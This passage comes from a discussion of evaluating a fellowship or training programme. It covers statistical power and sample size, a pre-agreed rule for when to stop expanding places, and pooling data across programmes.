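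A funder also should not treat a small study that finds nothing as a failure. With only 30 people on each side of the line, an evaluator would miss a true gain of 20 percentage points nearly two times in three. With about 185 on each side, the margin of error would be around 10 points. A funder and a programme could agree beforehand to stop adding places if a study of that size ruled out a gain of more than 10 points in the share of people working in the field and also found that participants got their first jobs no sooner. With 30 people on each side per cohort, one fellowship would need six or seven cohorts to reach that size, so pooling data with other programmes would allow the decision to be made years earlier.
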